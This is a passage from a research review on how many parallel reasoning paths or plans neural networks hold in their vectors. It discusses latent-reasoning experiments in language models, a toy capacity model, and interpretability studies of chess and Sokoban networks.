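| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Accuracy falls almost as much when the width stays the same. At eight and twelve layers, using the full width of 768 changes accuracy by less than two points. The added depth could therefore explain nearly all of the decline, perhaps because deeper networks are harder to train on this task.

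The paper's numbers don't all agree, though. Another comparison gives 95.2% for eight layers and 91.2% for twelve at width 768. If those figures are more typical, the narrower vectors score 14 points lower at eight layers and 19 lower at twelve, and the original conclusion looks much better supported. Variation between training runs may partly explain the disagreement, but it would have to be larger than the variation within the three runs.

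In the last row, the 12-layer network of width 320 gets 72.4% right with its thoughts and 70.0% without them, so it does almost all the work of solving the puzzles while processing the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn to extract the answer directly. Because this network hardly uses its thoughts to search, its low score is weak evidence about how many paths fit into a thought.

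At width 384, the four-layer network scores 90.5% with its thoughts and 32.7% without them, while the eight-layer network scores 81.6% and 73.2%. Only the shallower network relies heavily on its thoughts, though both have thoughts of the same width, so width doesn't explain the difference between these strategies. A network with eight layers has more opportunity to search before its first thought, much as the merging networks of Saparov and colleagues do.

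Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried to make up for narrow vectors by adding layers. They trained networks with widths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 and up to twelve layers. The best, with twelve layers at width 64, reached only 68.3% accuracy, and it still scored 65.4% without its thoughts. This is better evidence that depth can't replace width, because accuracy stayed low at every depth. But even the largest of these networks was small. In a standard transformer, twelve layers of width 64 have about 0.6 million weights, while two layers of width 768 have about 14 million. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the narrow networks lacked room for paths or had too few weights.

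The experiments also didn't count the states in the thoughts at each width. The two-layer networks of width 768 gave most of their probability to the correct next node and a substantial share to the alternatives, which is good evidence that they searched several branches. Applying the entropy count to the networks of width 128, 256 and 384 would show whether the number of branches grows with the width, or whether the narrow networks never learn to search this way.

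### Other models and larger tasks

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a width effect in a network that works quite differently, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The network learned to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, training on problems that needed up to five steps. It needed about one round of computation for each step, and with enough rounds it solved problems of up to eight steps perfectly. It failed at ten steps, but a wider version succeeded.

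A longer search usually reaches more nodes, so the wider network may have succeeded because it could hold a larger frontier. It may also have accumulated smaller errors over ten rounds. The experiment measured path length but not the number of alternatives at each step, so both explanations remain possible.

Researchers have counted the paths that language models hold, but they haven't tested the effect of vector width. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, trained existing language models to reason with weighted mixtures of word vectors. They wrote several alternative solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems and measured how strongly the model's thoughts supported each solution. On average, the thoughts supported about three or four. The second most likely solution typically had more than 60% of the probability of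 the most likely one, so the count doesn't just reflect many weak alternatives.

Different solutions to the same problem often share steps, which weakens the measure. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, two solutions both calculate 20 × 0.50 = 10. A thought that contains this step fits both solutions, even if the model is following only one, so three or four supported solutions may amount to fewer separate lines of reasoning. The count rose when Deng and colleagues trained a model to pack more written reasoning into each thought. Denser thoughts may hold more alternatives, or they may contain more of the shared steps.

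*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) adapted this measure for systems in which language models pass continuous thoughts to one another. The adapted measure compares the thoughts with a list of candidate reasoning paths and converts the entropy into a number of paths, as with the running totals. This number is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and equals the number of candidates if all are equally probable. It cannot exceed the number of candidates the researchers supply, so it is a poor way to find the most paths a vector could hold.

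The number of paths a network holds at once also depends on how it learned to use its continuous thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that a pretrained model fine-tuned with Coconut settles early on its answers to ProsQA questions, unlike the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch. A comparison of pretrained models of different widths would have to separate the effect of width from the effect of settling early.

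*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reproduced the basic Coconut results, obtaining 96.3% on ProsQA compared with 97.0% in the original paper. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment that varied both the width and the path budget, or tried it on a larger task.

Giving the network longer lists of digits wouldn't make the sums task a much harder test of storage, because many of the paths meet. A stronger test would need paths that rarely meet and an answer that requires the network to store how each path began.

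## Why training may settle on one line or a short list

Each line a network adds to its vectors makes it more likely that the best line is among those it holds, but also makes all of them harder to compare. Training rewards good moves, so it may favour fewer lines than the vectors can hold.

### A small model of the trade-off

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a trained network. It makes three assumptions:

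1. The network ranks the candidate lines roughly before it compares them. The best line comes first in half of all positions, second in a quarter, third in an eighth and so on. The top W lines therefore include the best one with probability 1 − 2^(−W).
2. Each line uses five active features with random directions, one for each move. Interference from W lines then adds noise of about √(5W/d) to the network's estimate of each line's value.
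3. The best line is worth 1 more than each of its rivals.

Comparing two noisy estimates again multiplies the noise by √2. With Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, this gives

chance of choosing the best line ≈ (1 − 2^(−W)) × Φ(1/(√2 × noise))^(W−1)

| Lines held (W) | Width 64 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 75.3% | 87.5% |
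| 4 | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 97.4% |

The best number is three lines at width 64 and about seven at width 768. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, although they all use the same estimate of the best line. This makes it much too pessimistic about long lists in narrow vectors. A more exact calculation still gives three lines at width 64, and eight instead of seven at width 768.)

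The best list length is roughly where the two kinds of failure are equally likely. The list misses the best line with probability 2^(−W), and a comparison goes wrong with a probability of roughly e^(−d/(4TW)), where T is the number of moves in a line. Setting these equal gives

W ≈ √(d / (4T ln 2))

Under these assumptions, a network needs four times the width to make good use of twice as many lines. The best number of lines falls as the lines get longer. At width 768, it is about 12 for lines of two moves, seven for five, five for ten and four for twenty.

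In the model, a short list almost always does better than a single line. At width 64, one line is best only if the network's first guess is right more than about 96% of the time. At width 768, the first guess would have to be wrong less than once in a billion positions, because the network compares two lines with almost no error. A smaller difference in value between lines shortens the list, but at width 768 one line does best only when that difference is below about 0.07, and then a wrong choice matters little. So if a wide network follows only one line, this kind of interference is probably not the reason.

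Training would also put little pressure on a list to change length once it is near the best length. At width 768, every list of five to ten lines comes within about two percentage points of the best result, so two networks with the same width could easily end up with different numbers of lines.

### Planning with limited resources

*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar trade-off in decision-making. A decision maker can take C samples from a large number of options, each with an unknown chance of success. Each sample shows one success or failure. The decision maker has to assign all the samples before seeing any results, and then picks the option that looks best.

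If every chance of success is equally likely beforehand, sampling M options L times each leads to a choice with an expected chance of success of

1 − (1^M + 2^M + … + (L+1)^M) / ((L+1)^M × (L+2))

With four samples, trying four options once each (0.65) is better than trying one option four times (0.50). With 100 samples, trying 100 options once each gives only 0.67, while trying ten options ten times each gives 0.87. An option that succeeds in its only trial has an expected chance of success of just 2/3, and about half of the 100 options will have succeeded, so more samples are needed to tell them apart.

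Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that, for large capacities, the best number of options grows with the square root of C. In the model above, the best number of lines also grows with the square root of the width. The two problems are similar because the width per line, d/W, plays much the same role as the number of samples per option.

At small capacities, though, their results don't support the idea that scarcity leads to a single line. With fewer than about ten samples, the best policy is to spread them as widely as possible. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) found that, in a related problem, the best policy at small capacity is to sample exactly five options, whatever the decision maker believes beforehand.

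Plans have several steps, so a tree represents them better than a list of options. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, gave each node of an infinitely large tree a reward that could be positive or negative and averaged zero. The planner could inspect C nodes, chosen in advance, and then follow the path with the highest total reward.

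Suppose the planner can inspect six nodes, and each is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. These are three ways to use them:

| Nodes inspected | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| One path, six steps deep | 0 |
| Six first steps | 0.97 |
| Two first steps, then two more after each | 1.19 |

Inspecting only one path is useless here because it gives the planner nothing to choose between. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that two branches at each node were best in most conditions, while one or three branches did much worse in environments where good nodes were common. Broader searches did better mainly when good nodes were rare (under 10%) or the planner could inspect fewer than ten nodes, and even then the advantage could be small.

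However, following two branches at each node produces 32 lines after five steps, so a network that used this policy would still have a lot to store unless it discarded lines along the way. These theories limit how many nodes a planner can inspect but assume that it remembers all the results perfectly. They also fix the whole search in advance, whereas a later layer of a network can drop a line based on what earlier layers have found. They show that ignoring most options can be sensible even without interference, but they don't explain why a network would follow only one.

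### Commitment in language models

Language models provide the clearest examples of a mixture collapsing into a single line. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied this in QwQ-32B, a model with 64 layers and vectors of width 5,120, using Soft Thinking, a method that needs no further training. Normally, the model picks one word at each reasoning step, and that word is fed back as input. With Soft Thinking, the input is instead an average of the vectors for all possible words, weighted by probability.

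If the model followed several words at once, it should stay more uncertain than when it reads a single word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the logit lens to measure this uncertainty, as entropy, at every fiftieth reasoning step on 500 mathematics problems. In every layer they checked, the entropy was almost the same whether the model read a mixture of words or a single word, and it was nearly zero at the end. When they replaced individual mixtures with their most likely word, the resulting activation vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction.

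The mixtures had little information to lose, because their average entropy was 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted words. Many of the less certain mixtures combined alternatives such as two kinds of bracket, which are hardly rival plans.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by mixing randomly chosen words in equal proportions. They used Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. In the finished model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many words were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum. Across the saved copies, the final entropy fell gradually as training progressed, and the researchers concluded that learning to predict the next word teaches a model to commit.

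The conclusion is plausible, but falling entropy is weak evidence for it. A network with random weights gives nearly uniform predictions for any input, including a single word, so entropy will fall as a model learns to predict anything at all. Low entropy in the last layers also doesn't rule out the network holding several lines in its middle layers, because the last layers have to predict one word, just as a chess network has to produce one move.

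Next-word training doesn't always reward certainty. If two words are equally likely to come next, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/2. But in ordinary training, each input is a definite word rather than a mixture, so training doesn't reward a model for learning to continue two words at once.

Fine-tuning could provide that reason. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took four pretrained models and used Coconut to train them on ProsQA, the graph puzzles from the previous section. They then removed the continuous thoughts and tested the models again:

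| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The thoughts made a difference of at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer dominated every thought, including the first. When the same model reasoned in writing, the next node on the path dominated until the last step. So the fine-tuned model apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

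Width can't explain this result. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's size (12 layers of width 768) from scratch, and those networks did depend on their thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered their scores by 57 percentage points in one comparison and 17 in another. These networks also differed from the pretrained ones in their training schedules and versions of the puzzles, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

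One experiment counts against next-word training as a complete explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first trained a small network to write out the correct path, one node at a time, and then trained it with Coconut. The network's thoughts still gave substantial probability to several branches, with slightly more weight on the correct one. So training on single paths, at least for a short period, doesn't prevent a network from learning to use mixtures.

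Fine-tuned GPT-2 may still search many branches in parallel while it reads the question, using the vectors of different words, like the small transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied. The experiment shows only that GPT-2 doesn't need to search in its continuous thoughts.

### The greedy pitfall

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined Soft Thinking in more detail. They tested three models with about 32 billion parameters on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. These are the average scores:

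| Model | Words chosen at random by probability | Most likely word every time | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary random choice for all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. They compared the model's next prediction after reading the full mixture with its predictions after reading only the most likely word or only the second most likely. The mixture usually led to almost the same prediction as the most likely word alone, while the second most likely word often led to a completely different one.

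This creates a feedback loop that Wu and colleagues call the "greedy pitfall". Suppose the mixture contains "check" and "capture", with slightly more weight on "check". The model continues mainly from "check" without comparing the two lines, so the next mixture contains almost none of the reasoning that would have followed "capture".

One word dominates many natural mixtures, and that alone could produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues therefore also selected steps where the two leading words led to different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The logit lens showed signs of both continuations in the first two or three layers. After that, the first word's continuation became stronger and the second's faded.

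Interference probably doesn't explain this. At width 5,120, two random directions have a typical overlap of about 0.014, so a word with weight 0.6 would change the reading of a second word, with weight 0.4, by only about 0.008. Real word vectors aren't random, but they would have to overlap far more than this to hide the second word. Even with 150,000 possible words, the threshold rule would allow about 54 to be active at once. The model seems to have room for both lines but not to have learned how to continue them separately.

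Wu and colleagues found that adding randomness improved Soft Thinking. In their most successful method, each word's weight is proportional to

exp((log p + g)/τ)

where p is the word's original probability, g is a random number drawn separately for each word, and τ controls how evenly the mixture is spread. A less likely word can then come out ahead, so the model doesn't always follow its first preference. This helps it try different lines in different attempts. It doesn't require the model to follow several in the same attempt, so better scores with this method aren't evidence of parallel planning.

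None of these models had been trained to process the mixtures they were given. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a chess network, which learns to use its own activations throughout training and never has to turn them into words between layers.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

A network trained with a reward for correct answers can learn how many options are worth keeping. Gozeten and colleagues tried this on the sums task, starting with one-layer networks that had learned to follow only the correct path. These networks answered correctly 39.8% of the time at width 24 and 43.5% at width 32.

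At each reasoning step, the network now sampled K running totals from its own probabilities, and the average of their vectors became the next thought. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The network made eight attempts at each problem, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely.

The table gives the accuracy after this training. It also shows how many equally weighted totals the third thought's entropy corresponds to, before and after:

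| K | Accuracy, width 24 | Accuracy, width 32 | Totals in third thought, width 24 | Totals in third thought, width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 51.6% | 1.7 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 55.7% | 2.2 → 1.4 | 1.7 → 1.8 |
| 6 | 49.7% | 50.4% | 2.3 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.3 |

Drawing three totals worked better than drawing one or six at both widths. This doesn't establish that the network keeps a short list of three paths, because it can draw the same total more than once. After training, the first thought held the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.1 totals for every K, down from about 1.4 to 1.6. The second thought also narrowed, and only the third kept a noticeable mixture. At width 32, the third became slightly broader for K = 3 and K = 6.

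So the networks fixed the sign of the first number early and left later choices open. A game player comparing different first moves would need to do the opposite.

The third thought ended up broader at width 32 than at width 24 for every K, as we would expect if width limited the number of paths. But the first two thoughts ended up narrower at width 32, so the results don't show a general increase in parallel paths.

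The advantage of K = 3 may come more from learning than from storage. With one draw, each attempt tries only one path. With six, the reward depends on a blend of totals, so it is probably harder to identify which total helped. A moderate number of draws could therefore be best even in a very wide network.

A smaller K isn't always better. On ProsQA, Gozeten and colleagues tried K = 6, 8 and 12 with four-layer networks of width 32, and the largest K gave the best results. A network that had first learned from written paths improved from 68.5% to 72.8% with K = 12, but didn't improve with K = 6. One that had already learned to use full mixtures improved only from 93.4% to 94.2%. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) uses the same basic method for language models, averaging K independently drawn words into one continuous thought. When the model is nearly certain, most of the draws agree, so the mixture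 shrinks to a single word even with no limit on its width.

### Training that produces mixtures

Training can also push a network towards keeping several paths. In *Emergence of Superposition* (September 2025), Zhu and colleagues analysed how this happens in the two-layer search network. The outcome depends on μ, which measures how strongly attention favours links that start at nodes the search has already reached. If μ is zero, the network can't identify which nodes come next. If μ is very large, the network puts almost all its weight on whichever node has the most links from reached nodes.

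Suppose the root links to A and B. A links to X, while B links to X and Y. The search has reached the root, A and B, and the correct path continues to Y. Five other nodes are out of reach. Increasing μ at first raises Y's probability by lifting Y above the five unreachable nodes, but it raises X's probability more because X has two incoming links. Beyond a certain point, X gains so much that Y's probability falls.

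Zhu and colleagues proved that μ changes in proportion to

(incoming links of the correct node) − (average incoming links, weighted by the network's current probabilities)

where only links from reached nodes count. In this example, training stops when the average reaches 1. At that point the network gives about 27% of its probability to X, 10% to Y, 18% each to A and B, 7% to the root and 4% to each unreachable node. It keeps several branches although its training target shows only one, because counting nearby links doesn't reveal which branch is correct.

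The result depends on the correct node having fewer incoming links than some other node. If the correct node has the most incoming links, μ grows without limit and the network becomes increasingly certain. μ also grows without limit if training rewards the network for choosing *any* reachable node, because X then counts as a correct answer and training doesn't penalise the network for favouring it too strongly.

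Zhu and colleagues checked this with a network of width 768 that solved 96.2% of the problems. The difference in attention between links at the edge of the search and other links rose for about 125 passes through the training data and then levelled off. When they rewarded any reachable node instead, the difference kept rising. The network could also extend the search in its third and fourth thoughts before it had trained on them.

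The proof gives all nodes perpendicular vectors, so it leaves out interference. It explains why a network with enough dimensions for this might keep a mixture, but not what happens when there are too few. The proof also uses simplified attention, covers only the second layer and assumes the earlier thoughts are already correct.

In a second analysis, published in May 2026, Gu and Fu studied what kind of training leads a network to an equal mixture of all the nodes it has reached. They used random graphs in which different paths rarely meet. They found that training works if it provides a target for every step, and proved that a target for the last step alone isn't enough. The training signal weakens with each step back from the last, and it halves each time if nodes have four outgoing links on average.

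The experiments used graphs of 50 nodes, vectors of width 64 and three steps. The cosine similarity between the last thought and the equal mixture was about 0.7 when training set a target at every step, and about 0.36 when only the last step had a target. If eight nodes had been reached, a vector containing four of them would have a similarity of 0.71 with the equal mixture, and a vector containing just one would have 0.35. So even the better training method produced a far from perfect mixture at the last step.

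The width of 64 leaves room for 50 perpendicular directions, so this experiment doesn't test the capacity limit either. But Gu and Fu argue that their analysis still holds when directions overlap by about 1/√d, which is typical for random directions. If they are right, moderate interference shouldn't prevent training from finding a mixture.

The two analyses are compatible because the training that Zhu and colleagues studied also provides the next node on the correct path as a target for each step. Ordinary training for a chess network scores only the outputs at the end of the pass and sets no targets for the middle layers. By Gu and Fu's argument, such a network might fail to learn a deep path mixture even with plenty of width. But their theorem covers only one way of searching, and the merging networks of Saparov and colleagues learned to search with a target only for the next step of the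 path.

### How to tell the causes apart

There are now at least four possible reasons for a network to follow few lines. They lead to different predictions:

| Cause | Wider vectors | Longer lines | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | More lines | Fewer lines | Adding unrelated active features makes the network lose lines |
| Commitment to an output | No change | No change | Several lines in earlier layers and one near the output |
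| One line is usually enough | No change | No change | More lines in positions where the first guess often fails |
| Too weak a training signal | No change | Fewer lines | Targets for intermediate steps increase the number of lines |

These predictions hold only if everything else stays the same, which is difficult to arrange. A wider network has more weights and may make better first guesses, so it could need fewer lines. A cleaner experiment would keep the network's full width for calculation but pass its thoughts through a narrower vector between steps. If interference limits the number of lines, widening only this vector should increase that number. If the limit instead comes from the network committing to its output, the number should stay the same.

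Longer lines cause a similar problem because they require more search steps as well as more storage. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving networks the same graphs but different questions. One network would only have to output whether a path to the goal exists, while another would have to output every step of the path. Both would search equally far, but the second would need to keep more information about each line, so interference should reduce the number of lines it holds. The graphs would have to be hard enough that the second network couldn't easily reconstruct the path afterwards.

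As a rough estimate from the small model, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would raise the best number of lines from about seven to about ten. Doubling the length of the lines from five moves to ten would lower it from about seven to about five. An experiment would need several training runs at each width and length because success varies so little near the best number. It would also have to count complete lines, not just first moves or reached states.

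Adding unrelated features is easier because it doesn't require training new networks. Researchers could find directions that don't affect a trained network's choice when added to its activations in positions with only one good line, then add the same directions in positions with several. Interference should remove the weakest lines first, and the damage should increase with the number of lines. The researchers would need to keep the changed activations within the normal range.

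## How game-playing networks spread plans over the board

Most of the estimates so far concern a single vector, but each of Leela's layers has 64 vectors, and networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban have one for each cell of the grid. A network could avoid much of the interference by storing different moves in different vectors. This is the main objection to a tight limit on parallel planning.

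In the puzzle that begins with a knight move to g6, the winning line occupies only two squares, g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the mate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found matching features in BT4, a newer Leela network. It had features on g6 for the black pawn that guards the square, and a cluster of features on h4 for the rook's attack. Near the end of the forward pass, another feature carried information from h4 back to g6.

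### How much room the extra vectors add

Suppose Leela stores each move in the vector of the square where the piece lands. A feature on g6 then doesn't have to specify g6, but it still has to specify which of the 64 squares the piece comes from, at which of five steps it moves and which line it belongs to. With labels for up to 128 lines, that makes 64 × 5 × 128 = 40,960 possible features per square. The threshold rule k < d/(8 ln n) then allows nine moves in each vector at width 768 and twelve at BT4's width of 1,024.

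The number of five-move lines that fit at width 768 depends on where the moves land:

| Where the moves land | Lines that fit |
|---|---|
| All in one vector, as in the earlier estimate | 2 |
| Every line has one move to the same square | 9 |
| On random squares | about 38 |
| Evenly over all 64 squares | 115 |

(With 38 lines on random squares, there is still a 6% chance that some square gets more than nine moves.)

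These figures are based on the same idealised random directions as before, and they don't include the capacity each square's vector needs for other information. Even so, spreading the moves across squares raises the estimate a great deal.

Real lines reuse squares more often than random ones would, though. Competing attacks on a king tend to use the same few squares around it, and a single line often uses one square twice. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, compared with 47% of the larger collection they started from. Four lines that each use g6 twice, as the knight sacrifice does, would take up eight of that square's nine places.

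Storing moves on separate squares also doesn't solve the binding problem. If the rook can go to h4 after either a knight sacrifice on g6 or a queen check, the vector for h4 has to record which first move makes the rook move work. Attention partly solves this, because an attention head can link h4 directly to g6, which marks the two moves as belonging together without a line label in either vector. But the head computes that link from the vectors, so they must still contain some information that makes h4 match g6 rather than the square of the queen check.

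Leela brings the lines back together at the output, where it scores each move from just two vectors in the last layer, those of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Lin and colleagues found that these two squares' share of the features' total effect on a move rises through the layers and approaches 100% at the end. Anything the network computes on h4 therefore has to reach the knight's two squares by the last layer. If a first move has five good continuations, the results of all five end up in the same two vectors, and all the moves of one piece share the vector of its starting square. The output needs only a score for each first move, so this sharing is less of a problem than it may seem, and complete lines are of little use in the last layer.

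A trained network may also pack its vectors more densely than the threshold rule suggests. Lin and colleagues approximated each part of BT4's layers with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 30 could be active on each square, while the threshold rule would allow only 13 at this width. The approximations captured more than 60% of the variation in every layer, so the extra features probably describe something real. But the researchers chose 30 themselves, and many of the 30 features may be too weak for the network to read reliably.

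### Two lines at once in Leela

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the player's move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. But they used only positions where Leela finds a single best line.

To look for a second line, Cruz selected 609 of about four million puzzles on the chess website Lichess in which Leela splits its probability between two lines, A and B, of three moves each. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each of the two moves that follow at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares.

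Cruz then used activation patching to disturb one square at a time. Disturbing the square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa, as expected when two moves compete for the same probability. But disturbing the square of B's *third* move often made A more likely too. Leela was apparently using information on that square to support B's first move, while line A had separate support.

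The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Cruz attributes much of this to the two moves splitting the probability. The effects also depended on which moves of a line share a square. Cruz shows results for four such patterns, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

This is the best evidence that Leela holds parts of two lines at once. It sets no upper limit on the number of lines, because Cruz looked only for pairs. Requiring the four moves to land on different squares also removes many of the cases in which lines would compete for room in one vector. A square's vector describes the current position as well as possible future moves, so disturbing it could weaken line B for a simpler reason, such as hiding a piece that B attacks.

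One attention head in Leela often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, it did this separately for each line. Cruz also built a few puzzles by hand in which two different first moves force mate. In these, the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. This could be a binding error that credits each first move with the other line's mate, or it could be harmless, since both lines win. No puzzle of this kind turned up in the Lichess collection, so Leela may rarely have trained on one, and it didn't always find a mate in the hand-built puzzles.

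Longer lines of play leave weaker traces in Leela. In puzzles with a single solution of seven moves, a probe on Leela detected the square of the seventh move only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Disturbing that square had a small effect on Leela's choice. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

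Lin and colleagues approached the question from the candidate moves. They removed each active feature of BT4 in turn and measured how much the probability of a given move changed. The 100 features with the most influence on a move form its pathway. They then compared the pathways of the two most likely moves with three measures:

- *Overlap* is the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in either.
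- *Cohesion* is the average relative change in a later feature when one removes an earlier feature of the same pathway.
- *Coupling* is the same average for pairs of features from different pathways.

The last column below converts the overlap into the approximate number of features that two pathways of 100 share:

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points) | 1.63% | 3 |
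| Confused (it leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling only 1.8%. So removing a feature strongly affects later features that support the same move, but hardly affects those that support the other move. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

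However, confident positions are the least useful for counting plans, because if the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10% and is hardly a rival. Confused positions are more useful, and in them the pathways share about 15 of 100 features. The overlap is harder to interpret there because the probabilities of all moves sum to 1, so a feature that raises the probability of one leading move usually lowers that of the other. This effect increases the overlap if the ranking counts features that lower a move's probability, and reduces it if the ranking counts only features that raise it.

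Low overlap also doesn't rule out interference, because two pathways can use entirely different features whose directions in the same vector are far from perpendicular. Coupling measures interference better, since it would pick up any disturbance that one pathway causes in the other. The 1.8% is encouraging, but a value from positions with two strong rivals would be a stronger test of the hypothesis.

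In one position that Lin and colleagues examined closely, BT4 gives a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, 28.8% to a queen capture on h7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Each move has its own pathway. The pathway for the capture on h7 includes features that carry the influence of White's bishop from d3 to h7, and removing that influence from three of those features lowered the move's probability to 23.4%. BT4 also tracks which squares Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied the "defended by a rook" feature onto h7, the move's probability fell to 9.3%.

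The three pathways nevertheless depend on shared information, and a single feature can determine which move the network prefers. Removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the capture on h7 to 90.6% and left the other two moves at about 1% or less. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how BT4 evaluates threats to its king and queen.

The example is also a poor test of whether BT4 stores several lines, because the queen capture on h7 is checkmate and leaves no further moves to store. BT4 may store continuations of the other two moves somewhere in its activations, but a separate pathway for a first move isn't enough to show that it does.

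### Lines that Leela finds but doesn't play

In some puzzles, Leela ranks the right move first after a middle layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. Nearly nine in ten involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

When Leela fails a puzzle, the winning line remains in its activations. A probe predicted the line's third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. The line also affected the output. The researchers cut a single attention link between the squares of the third and first moves in puzzles where the right move led until the last layer and patching had confirmed the look-ahead. This removed the right move from the top in 30% of cases.

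Leela can represent a line several moves long while selecting a different, quiet move. It may also represent a line that follows the quiet move, but nobody has looked for one. Or the quiet move may score highly just because it looks safe.

Leela seems to reject the winning line because its late layers put increasing weight on safety, not because of interference. When Sandmann and colleagues made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a vector to its activations, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Adding a vector doesn't make room for more plans, and the winning line was already readable without it.

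### Parallel plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a search program or an explicit model of the rules. The network has three layers with 32 numbers per cell, and it runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick.

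The researchers trained a probe to predict in which direction, if any, the network would next push a box off a given cell. The probe read only the 32 numbers for that cell. Giving it the numbers for neighbouring cells as well hardly improved its predictions, so each cell's numbers hold their own small part of the plan. Together, the predictions for all the cells form routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several of these routes at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

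Bush and colleagues also checked that the network uses these plans. They built 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route, and added the probe's directions to the activations to steer the network towards the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the network took the long route in 81% of attempts, compared with 4% for random directions.

But the routes for four boxes are parts of a single plan, because the network has to push all the boxes. Rival plans are alternatives, as when a chess player can play either a knight sacrifice or a queen check but not both. The probe could also give only one direction per cell, so it could not have revealed two rival routes that leave the same cell in different directions.

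### How two routes compete for one cell

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts directly in a separately trained network of the same design, and worked out much of how that network builds its routes. A channel is the number at a fixed place in every cell's vector. One channel, for example, is high in every cell from which a box will move down. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry information about future paths.

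The network extends a route using kernels, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every cell. If "box moves right" is active in one cell, an extension kernel activates it in the next cell to the right. Weaker kernels allow turns. Walls and targets send negative signals that stop the route from going too far. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

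This storage avoids superposition almost entirely. The network has separate channels for the push directions, which is possible because a cell needs only 16 features: four directions for boxes and four for the player, each with a near and a distant version. It even has several channels for the same direction, so width doesn't seem to be scarce. If the features were stored along random vector directions instead, a vector of 32 numbers would have room for about one active feature under the threshold rule.

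In one test level, a box can go right then down or down then right, and both routes are equally good. At first both are active. At the cell where they split, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger set switches the other off within a step or two. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active.

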